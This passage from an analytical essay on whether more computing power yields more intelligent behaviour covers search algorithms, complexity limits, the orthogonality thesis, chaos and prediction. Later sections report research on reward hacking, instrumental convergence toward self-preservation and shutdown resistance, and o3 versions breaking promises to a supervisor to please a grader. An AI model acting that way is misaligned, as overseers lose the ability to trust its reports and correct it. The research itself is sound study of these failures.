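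Good compared having an observation with not having it. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) asked more generally when one experiment is more informative than another. He defined the first experiment as more informative if, for every decision the statistician might face, it makes attainable every level of risk that the second does. This has the same form as the condition on machines, with attainable risks in place of feasible policies. Blackwell also proved that the first experiment is more informative if adding random noise to its results can reproduce those of the second, as a blurred copy of a photograph can be made from a sharp one. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) proved the converse without restricting the number of possible outcomes.

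Many pairs of experiments can't be ranked in this way. One medical test may catch every case but raise false alarms, while another raises no false alarms but misses some cases. Which is better depends on whether a missed case or a false alarm does more harm. A computer with more memory and a computer with more speed may be impossible to rank for the same reason.

These theorems don't apply directly to computing power, because they assume an agent that has already worked out everything its evidence implies. The digits of pi follow from its definition, so a real agent needs no observations to determine them, but it still needs time to calculate them.

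### Four limits

The guarantee about machines applies to the best program a machine could run, which may not be the one it is running. Extra computing power may not raise the best achievable score, because "at least as high" includes equal. The guarantee also requires that the goal and environment stay fixed, and that the environment neither react to the machine nor penalize its use.

Running the same program on a faster machine often doesn't improve the results. Russell and Subramanian give an example with three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose the procedures read addresses on letters, quality is the chance of reading an address correctly, and the next letter arrives after five seconds. The best choice is the five-second procedure, which gets half the addresses right. If the machine becomes twice as fast but keeps the same program, it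 reads each address in half the time and still gets half of them right. To reach 70%, somebody has to install the seven-second procedure, which now takes 3.5 seconds.

Extra speed can make an old program worse. Some early computer games timed their action by the speed of the processor, so they ran too fast to play on later machines. The guarantee still holds, because a better program for the fast machine would include pauses.

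A better program can also help on the same machine. When Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter, the best sequence of reading procedures did about 7% better than the best single procedure when letters came at the most productive rate. The sequence starts with a quick guess and improves it if there is time.

They also prove that extra speed can make up for not knowing when the deadline will come. The machine runs the best one-second program, then the best two-second program, then the best four-second program, and so on, keeping the best answer so far. In their simple model, whenever the deadline falls, a machine four times as fast as M that follows this schedule does at least as well as M running a program designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. If M's program needs t seconds to reach its answer, the schedule includes a stage of at least t seconds but less than 2t, and the stages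 through that one total less than 4t seconds. But someone still has to supply the best program for each length of time.

A faster computer's best score can be the same as a slower one's. In noughts and crosses, two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 different orders, so even a slow computer can work out a strategy that never loses, and a faster one can't do better. The best scores can also be equal when both are well short of perfect. If the mail sorter's machine were only 20% faster, the seven-second procedure would take 5.8 seconds and still miss the deadline.

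Holding the goal and environment fixed is difficult. If every member of a chess club gets a computer twice as fast, each member's environment changes because their opponents improve too, and the average score stays at half a point per game. The guarantee also doesn't let us compare a slow machine playing chess with a fast one trading shares, because they have different goals.

The last limit is that, in the formula for V(l, M, E), the machine affects the result only through its policy. The formula therefore leaves out electricity costs, as well as rivals who change their behaviour when they learn how powerful the machine is. A later section deals with environments where such things matter.

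### How far ahead a chess program can look

Chess shows how much the program matters even when two programs give the same answer. Suppose there are 35 legal moves in every position. A plain search that looks d moves ahead, counting each player's move separately, has to examine 35ᵈ final positions. That is about 53 million for five moves and about 1.8 billion for six, so a machine that can examine a billion positions before it must move can finish the five-move search but not the six-move one.

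Alpha-beta search skips positions that can't affect the decision. Suppose the program has found a move that guarantees at least a draw. It then considers a second move and finds a reply that wins for the opponent. It can reject the second move at once, because no other reply could make that move better than a draw. The program saves most when it looks at the best moves first. In 1975 Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore showed that, with ideal ordering, alpha-beta search examines this many final positions:

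35^⌈d/2⌉ + 35^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

The brackets round d/2 up in the first term and down in the second. For six moves the formula gives 2 × 35³ − 1 = 85,749.

| Moves ahead | Plain search | Alpha-beta search, ideal order |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53 million | 44,099 |
| 6 | 1.8 billion | 85,749 |
| 7 | 64 billion | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 2.8 quadrillion | 105 million |

With alpha-beta search, a machine that can examine only a million positions can complete a search six moves deep. A machine a thousand times faster searches less deeply if it uses plain search, but with alpha-beta it would reach ten moves.

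These figures are the most that alpha-beta search can save. Saving that much requires examining the best moves first, but a program doesn't know which moves are best before it searches, so it has to guess the order, often from a shallower search. If it examines the worst moves first, it may save nothing. However much it saves, it chooses moves as good as those it would choose without alpha-beta at the same depth. Simon's method of examining fewer than 100 lines saves far more but has no such guarantee, because the best move may be in a line it never considers.

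### Diminishing returns

The chess example also shows why extra computing power tends to help less and less. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the work of plain search by 35. If computing power grows by 60% a year, plain search can look one more move ahead about every seven and a half years, while alpha-beta search with ideal move ordering can look two more moves ahead in that time.

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, noted a similar pattern in chess in a 2018 blog post. Chess players are rated on the Elo scale, where a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64% against them. The ratings of chess programs rose in a remarkably straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Because hardware and software improved together, we can't tell from the ratings how much computing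 power contributed. If anything, the returns to computing power look more modest as a result, since both kinds of progress together produced only a straight line.

However, how modest the returns are, and whether they diminish at all, depends on what we measure. Elo ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds in a player's favour by ten. A program that gains 1,200 points therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent a thousandfold, and steady Elo gains mean that the odds grow exponentially. If we measure the share of points won in the same games instead, progress slows almost to nothing once the program wins nearly every game.

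Princeton CITP's post used chess to question whether machines that design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion. If the rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, its intelligence after time T grows roughly like T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. This would rule out an explosion, but machine intelligence would still grow without limit.

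### Does computational complexity put a cap on AI?

Some critics go further and argue that the difficulty of the problems themselves will keep AI from having large effects. Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. For many important problems, including finding the shortest delivery route, every known method that always finds the exact answer becomes hopelessly slow as the problem grows. The writer Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reconstructs the critics' argument before attacking it:

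1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are hard in this sense.
2. Agents can solve hard tasks only when the problems are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve problems only slightly larger than other agents can.
4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

The delivery robot shows why someone might believe the third step. Its better program needed about seven million steps to find the shortest route for fifteen parcels, and the work slightly more than doubles with each extra parcel. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only 23 parcels in the same time.

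Ramez Naam, one of the critics, gives the example of computational chemistry, which is still hard although a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s. Naam also applies the argument to AI design. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers could only design a successor 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern replies that the AI could easily copy itself, giving an equally intelligent successor.

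Gwern's main objection is that complexity results usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and agents rarely need those. Researchers have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company. People can also change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that robots can navigate without good vision systems.

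Even when two agents face the same growth in difficulty, one may be much faster or have far more machines. Gwern quotes Aaronson's point that any such limit on computers would plausibly apply to brains too. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution, not efficient solutions to every hard problem.

The last two steps of the critics' argument look weakest in competitions. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated 3358, while Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. With that gap, Komodo would be expected to score about 94% in a single game. If no games were drawn, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Small advantages can also compound, as they do for an investor who beats the market by one percentage point every year.

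Gwern finds the same pattern among animals. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse, and a human has 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern argues that ability rises much more slowly than neuron count, but humans still took over the planet. The comparison is loose, because there is no agreed measure of ability across species and human success also owes much to language and culture. But it shows that extra processing power can have very large effects even when its returns diminish.

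The reply refutes the claim that complexity theory caps AI near the human level. It gives less support to the idea that computing power brings intelligence, because approximate answers, rules of thumb and redesigned warehouses come mostly from better programs and better engineers, and people can use all of them too. When a task needs an exact answer to a hard problem, a computer that is a thousand times faster may still handle only eight more parcels.

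### Powerful predictors must be complex

Complexity theory also gives a reason computing power is necessary. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considered predictors, which are programs that guess each symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the symbols before it. A predictor has learned the sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. Legg measured the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor by the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

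Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof constructs a sequence in which each term is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is always wrong. The program that generates this sequence is just the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so every predictor fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself.

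A machine needs enough memory to hold its program, so a small enough machine can't be a powerful predictor in this sense. But a large machine may not be one either, because it could fill its memory with a long program that predicts nothing useful, or run a very short one that always predicts 0. Computing power is therefore closer to a necessary condition for powerful prediction than a sufficient one.

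The theorem has less bearing on practical prediction than it may seem to. The program that always guesses 0 can learn some extremely complex sequences, namely those that start with a long random string and then continue with 0s forever. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence whose nth symbol some program can compute in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, including any that a real computer could keep generating for long. To predict the next symbol after seeing n symbols, it runs every program of up to n symbols for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. One prediction after 100 symbols requires about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, working at the physical limit, almost 400 years.

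A program can therefore be short and powerful if it has an absurd amount of computing power. Legg's extension of the theorem to time and memory is more relevant to machines with less. Every predictor fails on the sequence made by computing its guess at each step and writing down the opposite, and generating that sequence takes only slightly longer than making the predictions. A predictor that can learn every sequence that can be generated within a given time must therefore take about that long itself. Gwern's objection to the critics applies to this worst-case result too, since the world may never produce a sequence designed to defeat a particular predictor.

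Legg's final theorem shows that any consistent formal system able to express claims about what predictors can learn has a complexity threshold. For any level above that threshold, nobody can prove within the system that a particular predictor learns every sequence up to that level, even when it does. Legg estimated the threshold at around 1,000 bits, which is shorter than a paragraph of text. Developers may build a predictor more general than that, but they will have to judge how good it is by experiment.

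## How intelligence depends on the goal

The guarantee about larger machines holds only while the goal stays the same. Pinker thinks that the dependence of intelligence on goals undermines the whole idea of superintelligence. The argument, as Pinker gave it in the exchange on Aaronson's blog, runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a strategy is intelligent depends on the goal, as with the basketball team that wants to lose, and on the environment. The same strategy can be clever under professional rules and stupid under college rules.
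2. A goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so something outside the system has to supply it.
3. No physical system knows every law and detail of the world it inhabits.
4. There are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments.
5. So there will be no single superintelligence, only "better and better gadgets".

The basketball example is right, because changing the utility function or the environment in the formula V(l, M, E) can reverse the ranking of two programs. The claim that nothing physical is omniscient is also true. The claim that goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent goes back to David Hume, and it needs a qualification. People adopt many goals as means to other goals, and these can be stupid, as when an unfit person who wants to get healthy decides to run a marathon tomorrow. Hume's claim is about final goals, which an agent pursues for their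 own sake, and some philosophers reject it even for those.

The conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow. Each combination of goal and environment gives a separate standard for ranking agents, but one agent may rank highly by many of these standards. A school can set fifty different exams and still have one pupil who comes top in most of them. Whether this happens depends on how much the exams have in common, and the number of exams doesn't determine that. Superhuman intelligence also doesn't require omniscience, because it only has to surpass people, who aren't omniscient.

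### Skills that serve many goals

A basketball team that wants to lose without anyone noticing needs much the same knowledge as a team that wants to win. Its players have to predict which shots will miss and how their opponents will react. Similarly, nearly all of a chess program's code, including the parts that generate legal moves and look ahead, doesn't depend on the goal. If a programmer reverses the sign of the utility function, the program will make very different moves because it will search for the surest way to lose.

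Prediction and planning are useful for most goals because achieving a goal usually requires knowing what one's actions will lead to. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a related idea called instrumental convergence, according to which a sufficiently intelligent AI is likely to pursue certain subgoals, such as preserving itself, improving itself and acquiring resources, almost regardless of its final goal. If agents with different goals need the same means, skill at obtaining those means will help all of them.

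Language models support this reply. In 2022 Pinker called GPT-3 awesome at its built-in goal of extrapolating text, but said that nobody used it to answer email or write articles. People now routinely use its successors for both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used versions of GPT-3 that had learned from human examples to follow instructions for a broad range of tasks. GPT-3 evidently learned things by predicting text that were useful for many other tasks.

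Pinker also asked who cares whether the best driving system would make a good babysitter, which is a fair point about engineering. A machine has limited time and memory, so a program that must handle everything may drive worse than one written only for driving. Specialised programs might therefore be the best at every goal, but a general system could still beat people at most goals, which is all that superhuman intelligence requires.

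However, "most goals" can't mean most of the utility functions that are mathematically possible. Suppose someone assigns a random utility to every microscopic arrangement of the world, so that even the motion of air molecules matters. Any action could lead to a vast number of arrangements, and their utilities would average out to nearly the same figure whatever the agent did. Planning would gain it almost nothing. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Planning works for us because we care about some features of the world and not about others, such as the waste heat from our brains. So Pinker is right that somebody has to choose which goals count. (A later section covers measures that average over many environments.)

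### Why scores for different goals don't compare

Suppose a delivery robot scores −13 and a chess program scores 0.85. We can't tell from these scores which is more successful, because a utility function has no natural zero or unit. If U describes an agent's goal, so does aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b, because the same action still has the highest expected utility. For example, if the robot's deliveries take 13 minutes on average, its score could be −13 in minutes, −780 in seconds, or 987 if we subtract the minutes from 1,000.

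Putting every score on a scale from 0 to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because it can be done in several ways. The trips of the robot from the first section last between 10 and 40 minutes, and average 13 when it takes the footbridge. If 40 minutes counts as 0 and 10 minutes as 1, a robot that takes the footbridge scores 0.9 on average. A chess program that averages 0.85 points a game against some set of opponents then looks slightly less successful than the robot.

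But we could equally let 0 stand for choosing at random and 1 for the best that anyone could achieve. A robot that tosses a coin between the two routes averages 14 minutes, and one that can check the bridge instantly averages 10.5. The robot that takes the bridge without checking now scores (14 − 13) / (14 − 10.5), or about 0.29. The chess program's score hardly changes, because a program that moves at random loses almost every game and a perfect one might win almost every game. The chess program is now far ahead, although neither agent's behavior has changed.

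### Measuring success in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a measure that uses only the order in which an agent prefers outcomes. Take the outcome the agent achieved, count the possible outcomes that are at least as good, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The result says how small a target the agent hit, and a logarithm turns it into bits:

bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one achieved / all possible outcomes)

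An agent that achieves the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because only 1 in 1,024 outcomes is at least that good. The second-best outcome scores 9 bits, because two outcomes are at least that good. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't change the number of bits. In principle, this lets us compare agents that have nothing in common. For example, a robot that finds the shortest of the 1.3 trillion possible orders for delivering fifteen parcels scores about 40 bits, assuming no ties.

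The number of bits depends on which goal we attribute to the agent. Suppose a basketball game could end in 1,024 ways, and a team achieves the best possible win. If the team was trying to win, only that one outcome is at least as good as the result, so the team gets log₂(1,024/1) = 10 bits. If it was trying to lose, the same result is the worst possible, so all 1,024 outcomes are at least as good, and the team gets log₂(1,024/1,024) = 0 bits.

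Yudkowsky argues that we should attribute a goal only when doing so shortens our total description of what we observe. Otherwise, we could invent a goal for which whatever happened was ideal. If 30 coin tosses gave a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, somebody could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit it with 30 bits. But specifying the sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, as many as recording the tosses, so it doesn't shorten the description. This test rules out invented goals, but it doesn't always identify the real one. After a single defeat, "they wanted to win and played badly" may explain the evidence about as well as "they wanted to lose", and we would need to see more games to decide between them.

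The number of bits also depends on which outcomes we count. If the robot reaches its target door in a street with 1,024 doors, it achieves 10 bits. If we count all 1,048,576 doors in the city, the same trip counts as 20 bits, although it was no harder. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes weighting outcomes by how likely they would be by default, for example if the agent did nothing. This makes more sense than counting doors, but we have to judge what would have happened otherwise. If the best outcome would have happened about half the time anyway, achieving it counts as only about one bit, however many other outcomes there are.

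The measure also ignores effort and luck. The robot gets the same 40 bits for its route whether it spends seven seconds or fifteen days computing, and someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery gets about 20 bits. Yudkowsky suggested dealing with luck by comparing a plan's expected utility with that of all other possible plans. A commenter asked how the measure differed from wealth or power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky replied that the measure wasn't meant to equate intelligence with a number of bits, and defined intelligence instead as "efficient cross-domain optimization". He also accepted that nobody can calculate the exact number for most real problems. The measure avoids an arbitrary choice of utility scale, but it requires a choice of outcomes that can be just as arbitrary.

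### Can any level of intelligence go with any goal?

Bostrom argued in 2012 that, in principle, an agent of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might therefore be to count grains of sand or make paperclips. He calls this claim the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like the axes at right angles on a graph.

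Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to find good means to an end. The thesis is hard to deny under this definition, because a planning program can accept almost any utility function as its input. The words "more or less" allow for odd cases, such as an agent whose final goal is to become stupid, or a machine with too little memory to store a very complicated goal.

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people exaggerate the chance of hostile AI by moving from this modest claim to a much stronger one. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial mind need not care about its reputation or resent free-riders, as members of a social species tend to. This is a good reason not to assume that AI systems will behave morally, but it doesn't tell us what goals they will probably have.

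Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a different objection. They reconstruct the standard case that AI endangers humanity from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is true only of general intelligence, which is the broad human kind or more of it, and the second only of instrumental intelligence, which serves whatever goal it is given. The conclusion doesn't follow if the premises use "intelligence" in different senses.

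Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A system with general intelligence could reflect on its goals and revise them, as people sometimes do. A system with only instrumental intelligence might not be dangerous, since programs already play the board game Go far better than any human but know nothing about the world beyond the board.

People who worry about AI reply that a powerful enough game-playing program would consider things outside the game. It might work out that it can't win if someone switches it off, and try to prevent that. Müller and Cannon answer that such a program's intelligence would no longer be merely instrumental. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a Go program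 that could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go.

Häggström replies that the program could consider this idea but would have no reason to accept it. An AI whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would need some standard for judging the change, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer paperclips, so it would keep the goal it has. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first one adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first AI would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

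On this view, all the reasoning in these examples is instrumental. Even the general who gives up a battle does so to win the war. The argument about AI risk therefore relies on only one kind of intelligence, which answers the objection that it relies on two.

Häggström concedes that this reply would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. The more practical weakness is that the reply is somewhat circular, as Häggström admits, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. Müller and Cannon are right that people revise their goals, which Häggström explains by saying that people don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. An AI system that acquires its goals through training, without a programmer writing down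 a utility function, may be in much the same position.

### When a more capable agent does worse

Section three showed that giving an agent more options can't lower the best score it could achieve. This applies only to scores on the goal the agent uses to choose. If its designers intended a different goal, more options can make the results worse by their standard.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of how this happens. It writes the reward for an answer as

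r = αq + (1 − α)s

Here q is how acceptable the answer is, s is an irrelevant feature that also earns reward, and α is the weight on q, which leaves 1 − α for s. Suppose s is the answer's length and α is 0.7. A short answer with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 earns 0.66, while a long answer with q = 0.6 and s = 0.9 earns 0.69. A weak system that can write only the short answer will produce a good one. A stronger system that can write both will choose the long one, so its reward rises from 0.66 to 0.69 while the real quality falls from 0.9 to 0.6.

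Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether this happens in practice. They took four simulated tasks and wrote nine flawed rewards for them. They trained agents on each flawed reward, then scored them by the intended goal. To vary the agents' ability, they mainly changed the size of their neural networks, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. Four of the cases show the range of results:

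| Task | Intended goal | Reward in training | What larger networks did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Short average journeys | High average speed | Stopped their cars from joining the motorway |
| Epidemic policy | Balance health, the economy and political cost | The same, without political cost | Imposed restrictions earlier, before hospitals showed signs of trouble |
| Insulin doses | Low cost to the patient | Low health risk | Gave more insulin, reducing risk but raising total cost |
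| The video game *Riverraid* | High score | Survive while shooting little | Survived longer and scored more |

In the traffic task, a smaller network let its cars merge, which briefly slowed everyone on the motorway. A larger one learned to keep its cars from merging, so the far more numerous cars on the motorway could keep moving fast. Average speed went up, but so did the average journey time, because the cars on the slip road were stuck.

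The agents did worse at the intended goal in five of the nine cases, and in four of these their behaviour changed suddenly once the network reached a certain size. This happened even though the reward and the intended goal were positively correlated in most cases. Greater ability did not worsen results in the other four cases, including *Riverraid*. The researchers deliberately used flawed rewards in these simulations, so the results show that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

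### Optimising for a flawed judge

Gao and colleagues studied the same problem in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Testing this with people is expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a reward model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of these to train smaller reward models with between three million and three billion parameters. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change how it ranks answers, so before comparing these models the researchers had to shift each one's scores so that the original language model's answers averaged zero.

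They then optimised the language model's answers for the smaller reward models and watched what happened to the gold score. In the simplest method, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Let d be the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write. It grows as n grows. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

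where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The gold score rises at first, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, the gold score also rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve.

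Larger reward models, and those trained on more data, withstood optimisation better. However, a language model with six billion parameters did not exploit the reward model's flaws more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold score peaked at almost the same point for both. The larger language model gained less from optimisation but wrote better answers overall. In this experiment, the damage came from optimising too hard for a flawed measure, and using a larger language model didn't make it worse. This limits how much we can conclude from the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic task.

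*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in newer methods, which train a language model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, again rose and then fell, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

### Siding with the grader

A model that tries to do what its developers want behaves the same as one that tries to please whatever grades its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and the company's leaders preferred another, and a second copy on documents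 with the preferences reversed. If both copies write code in the style they were taught the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preference ahead of the leaders'.

The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which trained capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leaders. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users and leaders. This counts against the explanation that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

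In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then either break the promise or fail to complete its task. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leaders want honesty, while others had learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
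|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The study covers one training run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The evidence for an increase was mixed on two of the four main coding tests. But the method also gave sensible results for a model that other researchers had trained with reinforcement learning and that had learned to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points.

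### By whose standard?

The larger traffic controller behaved more rationally than the smaller one when judged by average speed, the only thing it was rewarded for, but less rationally when judged by journey time, because it left cars stranded on a slip road. This doesn't show that the larger network was less intelligent. The reward was badly chosen, and the larger network was better at exploiting it. Nothing in the experiment suggests that it was worse at shortening journeys when rewarded for doing so.

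The same applies to the late version of o3. If a model breaks a promise in order to finish a task it believes will earn reward, it has chosen well by the standard of the grader's approval, but the supervisor who relied on the promise would disagree. Developers usually care about their own and their users' goals, so by their standard further training can make a model better at programming and worse at choosing what to do.

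Even the people an agent serves may disagree about which agent serves them better. In the insulin simulation, Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at about $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, the larger network's treatment cost more, even counting the emergencies it prevented. A patient who can easily afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network, while one who struggles to pay might reasonably prefer the smaller.

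## Environments where more computation helps little or does harm

Even with a fixed goal, how much an agent gains from extra computing power depends on its environment. A larger machine may do hardly any better than a smaller one, and it may do worse if other agents react to its power. Critics of the idea of superintelligence have argued that a faster mind would gain little because of chaos, scarce data, slow experiments and other people.

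### Errors that double

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues that the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future and plan for it, and that chaos limits how well any machine can do this. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting point grows exponentially.

Suppose a forecaster knows today's air temperature to within 0.1 degrees, the error doubles every day and a half, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 6.4 degrees. That takes six doublings, so the forecast is good for nine days. In general, if ε is the first error, Δ the largest tolerable one and τ the doubling time, the forecast lasts

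T = τ log₂(Δ/ε).

If the forecaster measures a thousand times more precisely, the forecast lasts only about ten more doublings of the error, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. It then lasts 24 days instead of nine. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 15 days.

In the paper's example, an object's position each second is the square of its previous position, minus 1.9. Someone who measures the starting position to within a ten-billionth of a metre can predict the object's movements for 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds.

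These gains come from better instruments, which a faster computer can't replace. It can divide the atmosphere into a finer grid, but halving the time step and the grid spacing in all three dimensions takes sixteen times as much computation. If this halves the error, a thousand times more computing power extends the forecast by only two and a half doubling times, or less than four days.

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that when weather simulations forecast more than about ten days ahead, they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for the place and season. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* cites research that puts the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data. A fixed limit is possible because errors in small eddies double faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement extends the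 forecast by less than the one before.

Heninger and Johnson note that people can often predict a chaotic system's statistics even when nobody can predict what it will do, and that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed. An agent can also manage without long forecasts if it can act often. A cyclist stays upright in gusty wind by correcting each wobble, without predicting the next gust.

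Chaos therefore limits how much extra computing power can help, but it doesn't refute the claim that more computing power allows more rational behaviour. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only minimally more capable than people, if at all. That would follow only if people were already close to the limits of prediction, and *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) points out that the existence of limits doesn't show that they are. Small gains in prediction can also be very valuable. Even *Limits of the Technological Singularity* accepts that a machine able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

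### Predicting how children's lives turn out

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020) reports on the Fragile Families Challenge, a test of how predictable people's lives are. Researchers had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000, and 160 teams used this data to predict six outcomes, including the child's grades at age 15. The best predictions were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model's. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique.

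To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected up to age nine, and the later grades of 2,121 children. The best team's average squared error was 19% lower than if it had predicted the average grade for everyone (an R² of 0.19). Its typical error was only 10% smaller, since the square root of 0.81 is 0.9.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

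prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error comes from differences in outcome between children who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for those children. A better program or a faster computer can reduce only learning error.

One boy, Charles, had predicted grades of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and in the term that counted he did his schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. When his mother made him work upstairs again, his grades recovered. No computer could have predicted this from data that ended when he was nine. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning. The survey could have included a question about this but didn't.

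Recording more about each child would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error. Even if an expert narrowed the data to 1,000 features and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a program would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 children, and more computing power would not increase the sample size.

Lundberg and colleagues don't know how much of the error was irreducible, so a much better program might still have beaten all 160 teams. But the teams tried many techniques, and the choice of technique made little difference, which suggests there wasn't much more to find in the data. The researchers also warn against generalising from one task, and expect predictions to be easier over a very short period, or when an earlier value of the same outcome predicts it well.

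### When a simple rule predicts better

With few examples to learn from, a program that uses more information can do worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, describe how managers decide which past customers are likely to buy again. Some use a simple rule, such as treating anyone who hasn't bought anything for nine months as no longer a customer. When two marketing researchers tested this rule on a clothing retailer's customers, it correctly classified 83% of them, while a statistical model that estimated how often each customer buys and when they stop correctly classified 75%. For an airline, the figures were 77% and 74%.

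Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results in terms of bias, which is error from a rule being too simple to fit the facts, and variance, which is error from a rule adjusting to chance patterns in a particular sample.

Suppose a delivery robot serves a hundred streets and wants to know the average trip time for each. The true averages differ from street to street with a standard deviation of two minutes, and trips to the same street vary with a standard deviation of six. The robot could use each street's own average so far. This has no bias, but after three trips its variance is 6²/3 = 12. Or it could use the average for all streets together, which has almost no variance but ignores the real differences between streets, so its expected squared error is about 2² = 4. It could also use a weighted mixture of the two:

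| Trips to each street | Street's own average | Average for all streets | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 36 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

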